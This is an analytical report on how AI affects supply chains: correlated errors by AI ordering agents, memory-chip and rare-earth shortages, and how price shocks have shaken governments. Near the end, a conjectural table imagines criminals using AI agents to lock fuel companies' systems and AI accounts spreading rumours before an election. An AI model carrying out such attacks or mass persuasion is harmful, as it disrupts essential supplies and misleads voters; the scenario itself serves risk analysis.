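There is a good case that better AI will solve most of these problems. The newer models made far fewer costly mistakes than the older ones, and training halved the remaining inconsistency. Ignoring goods in transit is a known error with a known correction. AI that outperforms the best human planners should make this error less often than they do, which should make ordinary shortages rarer.

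The main reason for doubt is that many firms might use the same few models. Errors in different shops' orders mostly cancel out only if they are independent, and a shared model could misread the same news for every shop.

| Correlation between the shops' errors | Typical error in the total order of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 660 |
| 1 | 2,000 |

A supplier can cover an error of 200 units from stock, but an error of 2,000 is a fifth of its output, and the firms further up the supply chain will magnify it.

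There is only indirect evidence that AI buyers would make the same mistakes together. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with AI models in place of people. The models showed many of the same average biases as people, but often failed to reproduce the spread of human decisions. These were older models without step-by-step reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that the weaker GPT and DeepSeek models behaved differently from each other, but the stronger ones behaved much more alike and both came close to the best strategy. Using models from different AI companies may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

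Agent bullwhip, however, shows that sharing a model doesn't make every error identical, because copies of the same model placed very different orders in the same game. But better training removes those random differences. The errors left over would be the ones that all the copies share, such as believing a false report that a port has closed. In the experiments by Long and colleagues, the most reliable agents were four copies of one model trained together. The best available way to make ordering more consistent could therefore make errors more correlated. No experiment seems to have tested this with many competing firms, or in a real shortage, when even a sensible buyer has reason to order too much.

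On this evidence, better AI would probably make supply chains cheaper to run and steadier in most weeks, but leave them exposed to rarer failures that hit many firms at once. Using a variety of models would help, but not enough. Kirilenko and colleagues note that unrelated trading programs in different parts of the market combined to produce the flash crash.

A firm could borrow the stock market's remedy by holding any order more than double the recent average until a person had checked it. In the worked example, the retailer's order for 7 would go through, but the wholesaler's order for 13 would wait, and the checker would learn by phoning the retailer that customers wanted only one extra case. The check would also delay some orders in a real emergency, so the firm would need to keep enough experienced staff to clear them quickly, even though these are the people it would be most tempted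 to let go after a few good years with AI.

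## Chip and rare-earth shortages during the AI build-out

Building AI can disrupt supply chains before anyone uses it. AI firms need enormous numbers of chips, and so do the makers of phones, computers and cars. Governments also treat the most advanced chips as strategic goods, and their disputes over chips have spread to the rare-earth metals that factories need for motors.

### How data centres outbid everyone else

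Most digital devices need two types of memory chip. DRAM holds whatever the device is working on, and flash memory keeps files when the power is off. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks 12 to 16 layers of DRAM into one fast component. Making one bit of HBM uses up the capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). If a factory making 100 units of ordinary memory moved 30 per cent of its capacity to HBM, it would make 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM, a fifth less in total.

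AI data centres also need a lot of ordinary memory, particularly to run AI agents. By January 2026 manufacturers were using their most advanced production lines for server memory and HBM, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Micron, one of the three big memory makers, decided to drop its well-known brand of PC memory. The Korea Times (2026) reports a forecast that servers will account for 56 per cent of memory revenue in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2025.

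The contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

| | Change, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| DRAM revenue | +369% |
| DRAM shipped, in bits | +4% |
| Computers shipped | −20% |
| Smartphones shipped | −22% |

The first two rows imply that the average bit of DRAM cost about four and a half times as much as a year earlier. The fall in phone shipments was the largest IDC has recorded, according to its *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Shipments of cheap phones fell most, because their makers had little profit to absorb the higher cost of memory. Apple shipped 4 per cent fewer phones and Xiaomi 29 per cent fewer, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with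 worse to come* (2026). Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026) gives the example of a PC that sold for $699 in early 2025 and contained $435 worth of parts. By the third quarter of 2026, the parts alone cost $699.

Small buyers also had trouble getting deliveries at any price. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes W5 Technologies, an Arizona firm that makes communications equipment for the military. The firm ordered servers months ahead of a contract deadline, heard in late May that they were on their way, and days later learned that the supplier had diverted them to a "more important order". It found replacements from three smaller manufacturers and met the deadline.

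So far the shortages have mostly been an expensive nuisance, since people who can't afford a new phone usually keep the old one. W5's experience is more worrying because it suggests that a supplier will put a data centre ahead of a customer whose product matters more to the public.

### AI demand, old cuts and hoarding

AI is the main cause of the shortage, but memory manufacturers' decisions also contributed. Memory prices started to rise in the first half of 2025 because manufacturers were discontinuing older types, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. Samsung had also slowed work on a new factory during an earlier memory glut. These decisions left little spare capacity when AI firms began buying.

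Phone and computer makers shipped about a fifth fewer devices in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Most of the memory they lacked went to data centres. Lost production was not the main problem, because total memory shipments rose slightly over the same period.

Hoarding made computer shipments look worse in some quarters and better in others. Computer makers and shops stocked up early in 2026 to beat the price rises, as IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) notes, so they needed less in the third quarter. Shipments fell by only 3.8 per cent in the second quarter, then by 20 per cent in the third. Across the two quarters the fall was about 12 per cent, which is probably closer to the real loss than the third-quarter figure. Some phone makers have now raised production because they fear worse shortages next year, the same kind of over-ordering that causes trouble in the Beer Game.

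Some AI demand may also be hoarding. American cloud companies had been bringing forward their orders since late 2025, and outsiders don't know how many of the chips are already running in servers. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the price rise.

### Why new factories take years

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, so memory is a chokepoint even when all three are working normally. Mint's *The global memory-chip shortage will cost us all* quotes the analyst Avril Wu as saying that today's output comes from investments made three or four years ago. Wu did not expect new factories to make a meaningful difference to supply until 2028. In January 2026 Micron broke ground on a site in New York State that it expects to cost $100 billion and take 20 years to build.

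Manufacturers can increase memory output more quickly by upgrading existing lines to fit more memory on each silicon wafer, or by buying existing factories. Micron agreed to pay $1.8 billion for one in Taiwan, but TrendForce forecast that the purchase would help only from 2027, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

The manufacturers also remember previous booms. A firm that spends billions on a factory may open it just as prices collapse, so the big three now want customers to share the risk. Buyers sign contracts for up to five years and prepay 25 to 30 per cent. These contracts give manufacturers more reason to build, but they also reserve future chips for companies rich enough to pay years ahead.

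### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The car industry had a similar chip shortage in 2021. Car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, so carmakers cancelled their chip orders, and chip factories gave the capacity to makers of laptops and phones. Car buyers then came back sooner than expected. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip factory made the shortage worse.

The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the chip shortage would reduce car production by 7.7 million vehicles that year and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion. That is about $27,000 in lost revenue for each vehicle not built, often because carmakers lacked a chip that cost a few dollars. The worst of the shortage was over after about two years, though some models were hard to get for longer.

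That shortage seems to have stopped more assembly lines than the memory shortage has. The car firms in "The Mad Dash For Memory Chips" complain mainly about cost and uncertainty. An American developer of driver-assistance systems paid up to 40 times its budgeted price for one component, and the head of Karma, a small luxury carmaker, flew to South Korea four times in six months without getting a firm answer on prices and delivery dates.

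The memory shortage may last longer than the 2021 chip shortage. In 2021 carmakers were competing for chips with consumer electronics firms, whose sales soon cooled, but now they are competing with AI companies that are much less sensitive to price. IDC doesn't expect the phone market to recover before 2028, more than two years after memory prices began to rise sharply in late 2025.

### How chip limits and rare-earth limits became linked

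Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, largely to slow its development of AI. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. It also blacklisted another 140 organisations, according to Squire Patton Boggs. China then banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says most observers saw this as retaliation.

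China's strongest leverage comes from rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, and China refined 91 per cent of the world's supply of these magnet metals in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Within weeks some carmakers ran out of magnets. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan.

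The next round began in September 2025, when the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. One blacklisted company, Wingtech, owned Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer of cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia around the same time, citing concerns about how it was run. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and Honda had to halt a factory in Mexico. In October China also announced much wider controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

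Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year and agreed to let Nexperia's plants ship again, while the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule and dropped the threatened tariff. The deal also covered soybeans and fentanyl (Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*). But it left the April controls in place, according to Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025). The White House said China would make licences much easier to get, but two weeks later the two sides were still arguing about what that meant (NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*).

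### Where the rules stand

The American rule of 19 November 2026 closes a gap in the chip limits that let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on the best American chips, which they could not import. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

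| Measure | What prompted it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US (December 2024) | US limits on AI chips and equipment | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | US tariffs | In force, with promises of easier licences |
| US rule on subsidiaries (September 2025) | Blacklisted firms buying through companies they own | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
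| China's wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | The subsidiaries rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on remote access (November 2026) | Chinese firms using AI chips abroad | In force |

China threatened countermeasures to the new US rule, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. But five days after the rule took effect, China extended its pause on the gallium ban. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that bringing back the rare-earth controls would wreck a truce that China wants to keep. Even with the truce, rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 dispute, according to Digi24's *Dincolo de strălucirea summitului*.

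AI explains only part of this conflict. The magnet shortage that closed car plants in the spring of 2025 followed a dispute over tariffs, and would probably have happened even if nobody had been building AI. The December 2024 exchange was mostly about AI. The Nexperia affair is somewhere in between, because the American blacklist also covers companies that have nothing to do with AI. The truce could also fail for other reasons, such as the 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity that the United States announced plans for in late November.

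### Will high prices end the shortages?

High prices have eventually ended every past shortage of memory chips, as economists would expect. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School cited by TechRadar, expects new supply to end this boom in late 2027 or 2028. SK hynix says the shortage will last through 2030, but it profits if customers believe that. Buyers also use less memory when prices are high. Motorola, for example, halved the storage in its latest Edge phone.

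China could also add supply. *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in Q2 2026* (Choi, 2026) reports as its headline finding that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT "soars". A bill before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an analyst who calls it a likely "red line" for Beijing. If the bill passed, it could provoke retaliation and slow CXMT, one of the few companies able to relieve the shortage.

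Rare earths are a less encouraging precedent. Prices soared after China cut exports in 2010, then collapsed as buyers found ways to use less and other mines opened. The main American producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. High prices had ended the shortage, but China still dominated supply because investors had no protection once prices fell.

AI might ease the shortages by designing magnets that need no rare earths, or AI models that need less memory. This is plausible because AI is already good at searching through many possible designs. But a carmaker has to test whether a new magnet can withstand years of heat and vibration, and someone has to build a factory to make it. More efficient models may not reduce demand for memory either, if people use AI more as it gets cheaper.

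### What a faster race would add

Suppose AI data centres take half of all DRAM, or 50 units out of 100. "The Mad Dash For Memory Chips" forecasts that capacity will grow by 50 per cent by 2028, which would bring output to 150 units. If AI demand grew by half, everyone else would have 75 units, up from 50. If it doubled, they would still have 50, and if it tripled, AI companies would want the entire supply.

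A company that thought it was close to AI that outperforms the best human experts at most tasks would have reason to pay almost any price for memory chips. Makers of hospital monitors and telephone equipment would be bidding against it. These manufacturers need only a small share of the world's chips, so governments could reserve enough for them with little effect on AI companies, provided they had worked out beforehand which manufacturers needed which chips.

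Shortages caused by politics could worsen much faster, because a ministry can stop exports in a day, while a new mine takes years to open. If the American government believed that China was about to build superhuman AI, it would probably tighten its chip limits, and China would then have less to lose by cutting off rare earths. China could also bring back its export ban on gallium and germanium, which would hurt chipmakers just as they were trying to expand. Rare-earth magnets, at least, are easy to stockpile, because they don't spoil and an electric car's motor needs only a kilogram or two.

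## How price rises and shortages have shaken governments

Sharp rises in food or fuel prices have often led to street protests and turned voters against the government, because people can't put off buying either for long. Higher memory chip prices, by contrast, have not brought down a government. Price rises can lead to a government's defeat without damaging democracy, since democracy requires governments to leave office when they lose elections.

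### Food prices and unrest, 2007 to 2011

World food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, fell, and peaked again in early 2011. *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa* (Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam, 2011) counts more than 60 food riots in 30 countries in 2008. The second peak coincided with the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010.

The timing alone doesn't show that prices caused the unrest, because unrest can also raise prices, for example when rioters block the roads to a market. Bellemare's *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest* therefore uses natural disasters to pick out price changes that unrest could not have caused, such as a rise in food prices in distant countries after a flood ruins a harvest. In monthly international data from 1990 to 2011, higher food prices led to more unrest, but more volatile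 prices did not.

This method assumes that disasters cause unrest only by raising food prices, but people may protest because their government handled a flood badly. International data also can't show which countries will have riots.

Lagi and colleagues made the bolder claim that riots become likely once the United Nations' Food Price Index, as then calculated, passes 210. They calculated a probability of less than one in 10 million that the riots clustered above that level by chance. But they chose the threshold after seeing when the riots had happened, and most of the riots came in two bursts, so the evidence is closer to two independent events than to dozens. When they treated the Arab uprisings as a single event, the probability of a coincidence rose to almost 6 per cent.

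They deserve some credit for warning the American government about food prices and unrest on 13 December 2010, four days before the Tunisian uprising began. They also predicted that the underlying price trend would cross the threshold in 2012 or 2013, bringing persistent and growing unrest. Prices stayed high, but a threshold is not much use for predicting riots if prices hover around it for years. When the index had stood at 210 for three months, Bar-Yam described the world as "at a simmer", according to GlobalCapital's *Ministers urged to act on 'simmering' food prices*.

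### Tunisia's revolution and its reversal

Tunisia, where the Arab Spring started, fits this theory worst. Cincotta (2014), in *High Food Prices an Unlikely Cause*, points out that Tunisians weren't paying world prices. The government tightly controlled the prices of about 30 per cent of common foods, and consumer food prices fell slightly between November and December 2010. A World Bank report estimated that only about 5 per cent of a rise in world food prices reached Tunisian shoppers within six months, compared with 33 per cent in Egypt. At those rates, a 30 per cent rise in world prices would raise food prices within six months by about 1.5 per cent in Tunisia and 10 per cent in Egypt.

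In early January 2011 the government of Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, promised to make basic foods cheaper, but the protests continued. Tunisians were angry about unemployment, corruption and the police, and Ben Ali fled the country that month. Food prices may have mattered more in Egypt, where crowds chanted for "bread, freedom and social justice". The Center for Climate and Security (2014) published a study that uses food prices recorded by 47 African countries in their own cities instead of a world index.

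Unrest brought down autocrats in both countries, but the elected governments that followed were vulnerable too. In Egypt, petrol shortages and power cuts added to the protests of June 2013, and the army then removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Tunisia's democracy lasted longer. The country adopted a new constitution in 2014 and held several free elections, but the economy stayed weak and governments changed often. In July 2021, during a severe wave of Covid, President Kais Saied used an emergency clause in the constitution to suspend parliament. Many Tunisians celebrated in the streets. Saied then ruled by decree, replaced the constitution, and won the 2024 election after the authorities jailed or excluded most of his serious rivals.

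Food prices explain neither the start nor the end of Tunisian democracy. But years of disappointment about jobs and living standards made it easier for Saied to shut parliament, because few people wanted to defend it.

### Inflation and the elections of 2024

The inflation that began in 2021 reached rich countries as well as poor ones. Consumer prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the United States in the year to June 2022, and by 11.1 per cent in Britain in the year to October 2022. The pandemic had closed factories and clogged ports just as people stuck at home were buying more goods. A shortage of car chips, for example, helped push up American used-car prices by about 40 per cent in a year. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made fuel and grain more expensive. Heavy government spending and low interest rates also contributed, though economists still disagree about how much.

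Inflation had slowed by 2024, but prices were still rising, and American shoppers were paying about a fifth more than at the start of 2021. In 2024 the British Conservatives lost power after 14 years, the Democrats lost the White House, and Botswana's ruling party lost an election for the first time since independence in 1966. The governing parties of India, Japan and South Africa lost their majorities.

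It is hard to say how many of those votes they lost because of inflation. Nearly every country had high inflation at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group of unaffected countries. Voters also had other complaints, such as scandals in Japan and power cuts in South Africa. Surveys that ask people why they switched only partly answer the question, since people who already dislike a government tend to judge its economic record more harshly. Inflation probably hurt most governments, but it did not decide every result. In Mexico, which also had high inflation, the governing party won easily.

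None of these defeats was in itself a failure of democracy. The losers in Britain and the United States accepted the results, and Botswana's president conceded before officials had finished counting.

An election like this can still lead to democratic backsliding, because people who vote for a candidate to bring down prices also get the rest of the candidate's programme. Donald Trump's promise to steady the economy helped him win voters in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *How War in Iran Is Colliding With Trump’s Economic Priorities*. The V-Dem Institute then recorded a steep fall in Congress's ability to constrain the president. Inflation may have helped elect the president under whom that fall happened, though it didn't cause the fall itself.

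### Fuel prices and the war with Iran

In 2026 high prices hurt Trump's own party. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iranian attacks soon largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In 2024 about a fifth of the oil the world used passed through it. The United States got only about 7 per cent of its imported oil that way, according to NBC Chicago's *Here's a look at recent Illinois gas prices*, but American drivers still paid more because oil trades on a world market.

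| Time in 2026 | Average American petrol price (per gallon) |
|---|---|
| Before the war | $2.98 |
| About three months into the war | $4.24 |
| Nearly seven months into the war | $4.44 |

The last price was 49 per cent higher than the first. By then diesel had passed $6 for the first time, according to The Daily Beast's *Grim Warning Spells Doom for Trump Ahead of Big Vote*. Moody's Analytics estimated that the first three months alone cost the average household about $750, Fox News' *Republicans face ticking midterm clock* reports.

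The damage could not end quickly. In April the two sides announced that ships could use the strait during a ceasefire, and oil prices fell. But petrol prices follow oil prices up quickly and down slowly, as John (2026) notes in *High gas prices become another midterm warning sign for Republicans*. An oil analyst told Fox News that even if the strait reopened at once, trapped tankers and damaged equipment would delay a return to normal until the last three months of the year. The relief didn't last, and in late October diesel was still close to its record price and Houthi rebels allied to Iran were attacking Saudi oil facilities.

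In the first week of the war, 45 per cent of American adults said that higher fuel prices would weaken their support for it. By 19 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, a Reuters/Ipsos poll put Trump's approval at 31 per cent and gave the Democrats a lead of 47 to 35, according to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026).

The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Trump's tariffs had also made him unpopular. Opposition to the war is even harder to separate from anger about fuel. Noor Dubow, a dispatcher at an Ohio trucking firm who usually votes Republican, saw the effect of fuel prices every day at work. But in AP's *How Trump’s ‘little detour’ to Iran became a roadblock*, he explained his shift towards the Democrats by complaining that Republicans in Congress weren't holding Trump accountable.

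The fuel shock was severe and lasted most of an election year, but Americans still voted on the party in charge. Dubow had cast an early ballot by late October. This suggests that a supply shock can hurt a government without weakening democracy.

### Financial crises and the far right

Voters sometimes turn to more extreme parties instead of the ordinary opposition. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, although its figures on extremist parties start only in 1919. On average, far-right parties won about 6 per cent of the vote in the five years before a banking crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after it. The far left made no similar gain. Strikes, riots and demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to almost three.

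To check whether any economic trouble has the same effect, Funke and colleagues compared recessions that involved a banking crisis with those that didn't. The table gives their estimates for 1950 to 2014, with ranges showing the uncertainty in each.

| Type of recession | Rise in the far-right vote after five years | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| With a banking crisis | 36% | 22% to 49% |
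| Ordinary | 9% | −2% to 19% |
| Severe, without a banking crisis | 29% | −20% to 78% |

(The rises are relative to the party's earlier vote, so a 36 per cent rise would take a party from 10 per cent to 13.6. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, so the percentages are approximate.)

Ordinary recessions clearly helped the far right less than banking crises did. Severe recessions without a banking crisis are more relevant to a supply shock, but there is too little evidence to say much about their effect, which could have been zero or larger than that of a banking crisis. Funke and colleagues conclude that banking crises are special, but the five-year figures don't establish this.

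Their evidence on support for governments is clearer. In the second year after a banking crisis began, governing parties' vote was about 9 per cent lower than before. In the third year of a severe recession without a banking crisis, it was about 9 per cent higher, which suggests that people rallied behind the government. The researchers suspect that voters excuse governments for wars, natural disasters and oil shocks, but blame politicians for banking crises and the bank rescues that follow. The fuel shock of 2026 fits this explanation if voters judged it by its cause. Many Americans thought the war was not worth fighting, so the president who had started it could hardly present expensive petrol as bad luck.

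These comparisons cover many countries and a long period, but they can't rule out that something else, such as rising inequality, both helped to cause the crises and benefited the far right. The far-right category also includes populist parties that accept elections, such as the UK Independence Party, so a rise in the far-right vote isn't the same as a decline in democracy. Most of the effects faded within ten years. The researchers later argued in *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists* (History News Network) that the 2008 crisis was still helping far-right populists.

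### Austerity and the Nazi vote

Germany in the early 1930s is the worst case of an economic crisis destroying a democracy. The Nazi Party's vote share rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 18 per cent in 1930 and about 38 per cent in July 1932. Unemployment, the usual explanation, seems insufficient on its own, because it was also very high in the United States and unemployed Germans were more likely to vote Communist.

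*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examines the government's response instead. Between 1930 and 1932 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes to balance the budget. The researchers compared about 1,000 districts and 100 cities over four elections and found that the Nazis did better where austerity was harsher. When two places differed in austerity by a typical amount, the Nazi vote tended to be higher in the harder-hit place, by a quarter to a half of the typical difference in that vote between places.

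Places that suffered more in the Depression might have had both deeper cuts and more Nazi voters. To account for this, the researchers relied on Brüning's cuts being national. A city that had relied heavily on money from Berlin in 1929 lost more of its budget than one that had not, whatever its voters thought of Hitler. The researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets. Both methods gave similar results.

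Cuts to health and welfare were most strongly linked to the Nazi vote, and death rates rose more where health spending fell more. This suggests that people were reacting to real suffering, though the evidence on deaths covers fewer cities. The Nazis also campaigned on the issue. Twelve days after Brüning's last big austerity package, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that the package would help his party to victory.

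The study explains why the Nazis did better in some places than in others, and its authors accept that austerity was one cause among several. It isn't evidence about inflation, because prices in Germany were falling. Votes alone did not put Hitler in power, since the Nazis never won a majority in a free election and President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933. By then Germans were used to government by emergency decree, which Brüning had relied on to impose his cuts. Within a month of taking office, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties under the same article of the constitution.

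### When a shock becomes dangerous

Tunisia's government kept bread cheap but was overthrown in a revolution, while the governments of Britain and Botswana let prices rise and were voted out. Having a peaceful way to remove leaders seems to matter more than being able to control prices. Angry people can wait for the next election where elections work, but elsewhere they can only take to the streets, and whatever replaces the old government may be no better.

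Long shocks are more dangerous than short ones. After banking crises, the estimated gain for the far right grew in each of the first five years. Prices can also stay high long after the shortage that raised them has ended, so a government can lose the next election even if it has repaired the supply chain.

People put up with hardship more easily if they think everyone is sharing it. Brüning's income-tax rises were proportionally largest for people on lower incomes. A shortage caused by AI could look similarly unfair. If data centres outbid hospitals for chips or pushed up household electricity bills, most voters would think someone was to blame.

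Emergency powers are the most direct link between a shock and the end of a democracy. Brüning and Saied both used powers that their constitutions gave them, and both could point to a real crisis. Governments need to act quickly in a shortage, for example to ration fuel. But emergency powers become dangerous when they let a government bypass the legislature for months, or when only the leader can end the emergency. In South Korea, by contrast, parliament had the power to end martial law and did so with a single vote.

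### A fuel shortage before an election

Suppose criminals use AI to attack a country's fuel companies six weeks before an election. The table shows one way this could lead to the country losing its democracy.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI agents lock the office computers of several fuel companies on the same day. | Conjectural | AI has broken into hardened networks in simulations, but not several well-defended companies at once. |
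| 2. The companies stop deliveries, although they have plenty of fuel. | Documented | In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut the largest fuel pipeline in the United States after an attack on its office computers. |
| 3. Drivers fill up early and petrol stations run dry. | Documented | This happened within days of the Colonial shutdown. |
| 4. The shortage lasts until polling day because there are too few recovery teams. | Conjectural | Jaguar Land Rover stopped for five weeks, but it had plenty of expert help. |
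| 5. Voters blame the government. | Partly documented | They did so over fuel prices in 2026, but they might rally behind a government under attack. |
| 6. AI accounts convince many people that the government is saving fuel for its own supporters. | Conjectural | AI can persuade people in conversation, but no known swarm has changed a community's politics. |
| 7. The government uses emergency powers to postpone the election. | Conjectural | Leaders have misused such powers in other crises. |
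| 8. Courts, officials and legislators let it stay in power. | Conjectural | South Korea's did not. |

The story would most likely end at step 5, with the government losing the election or surviving it. It would reach the last step only if all five conjectural steps happened. If each independently had a one in three chance, the chance of all five would be (1/3)⁵, or about 1 in 240.

But the steps would not be independent. A long shortage makes rumours easier to believe, and rumours and queues make a postponement easier to justify. Bales has this kind of interaction in mind in his polycrisis model. If the first step still had one chance in three, but each of the other four had two chances in three, the chance of all five happening would be about 1 in 15. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but these invented ones show that the danger depends heavily on whether each failure makes the next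 more likely.

Superhuman AI would help the attackers most with steps 1, 4 and 6. The last two still depend on people in office, so a country can prepare for them without predicting anything about AI. It could require the legislature's consent to postpone an election, for example, and set a firm limit on the delay.

### From political breakdown to failed supply

Political instability can also damage supply chains, which depend on governments to make competent decisions and correct bad ones. After banking crises since 1950, parliaments have typically become more divided and governments weaker. Funke and colleagues think this probably slows economic recovery, because reforms are harder to pass when no party can form a majority.

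Weak checks on a leader may be just as harmful. The fuel shock of 2026 began with a president's decision to go to war, and Republicans in Congress largely united to block measures that would have limited his war powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans face a midterm verdict as Iran war drags on* (2026). A stronger Congress might still have supported the war, but it could have asked about the strait before tankers stopped using it.

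In Tunisia, shoppers queued for bread in 2022 and 2023, after Saied had taken control. The war in Ukraine and a drought were partly responsible, but the state was also struggling to pay for imported grain. Saied blamed speculators, and by then he had dissolved the elected parliament that could have questioned him.

In Sri Lanka, government policy damaged supply, and shortages then destabilised the government. In 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa suddenly banned chemical fertiliser, and the rice harvest shrank. The country then ran out of foreign currency and couldn't pay for enough fuel, food or medicine. Hossain and Scott-Villiers (2022) reported in *21st century food riots* that protests had started by April 2022, just after world food prices hit a record. In July crowds occupied the president's residence and he fled the country. Parliament chose a successor, as the constitution required.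 The government rationed petrol with a QR code for each vehicle, and the queues got shorter. Two years later voters replaced the new president in an ordinary election.
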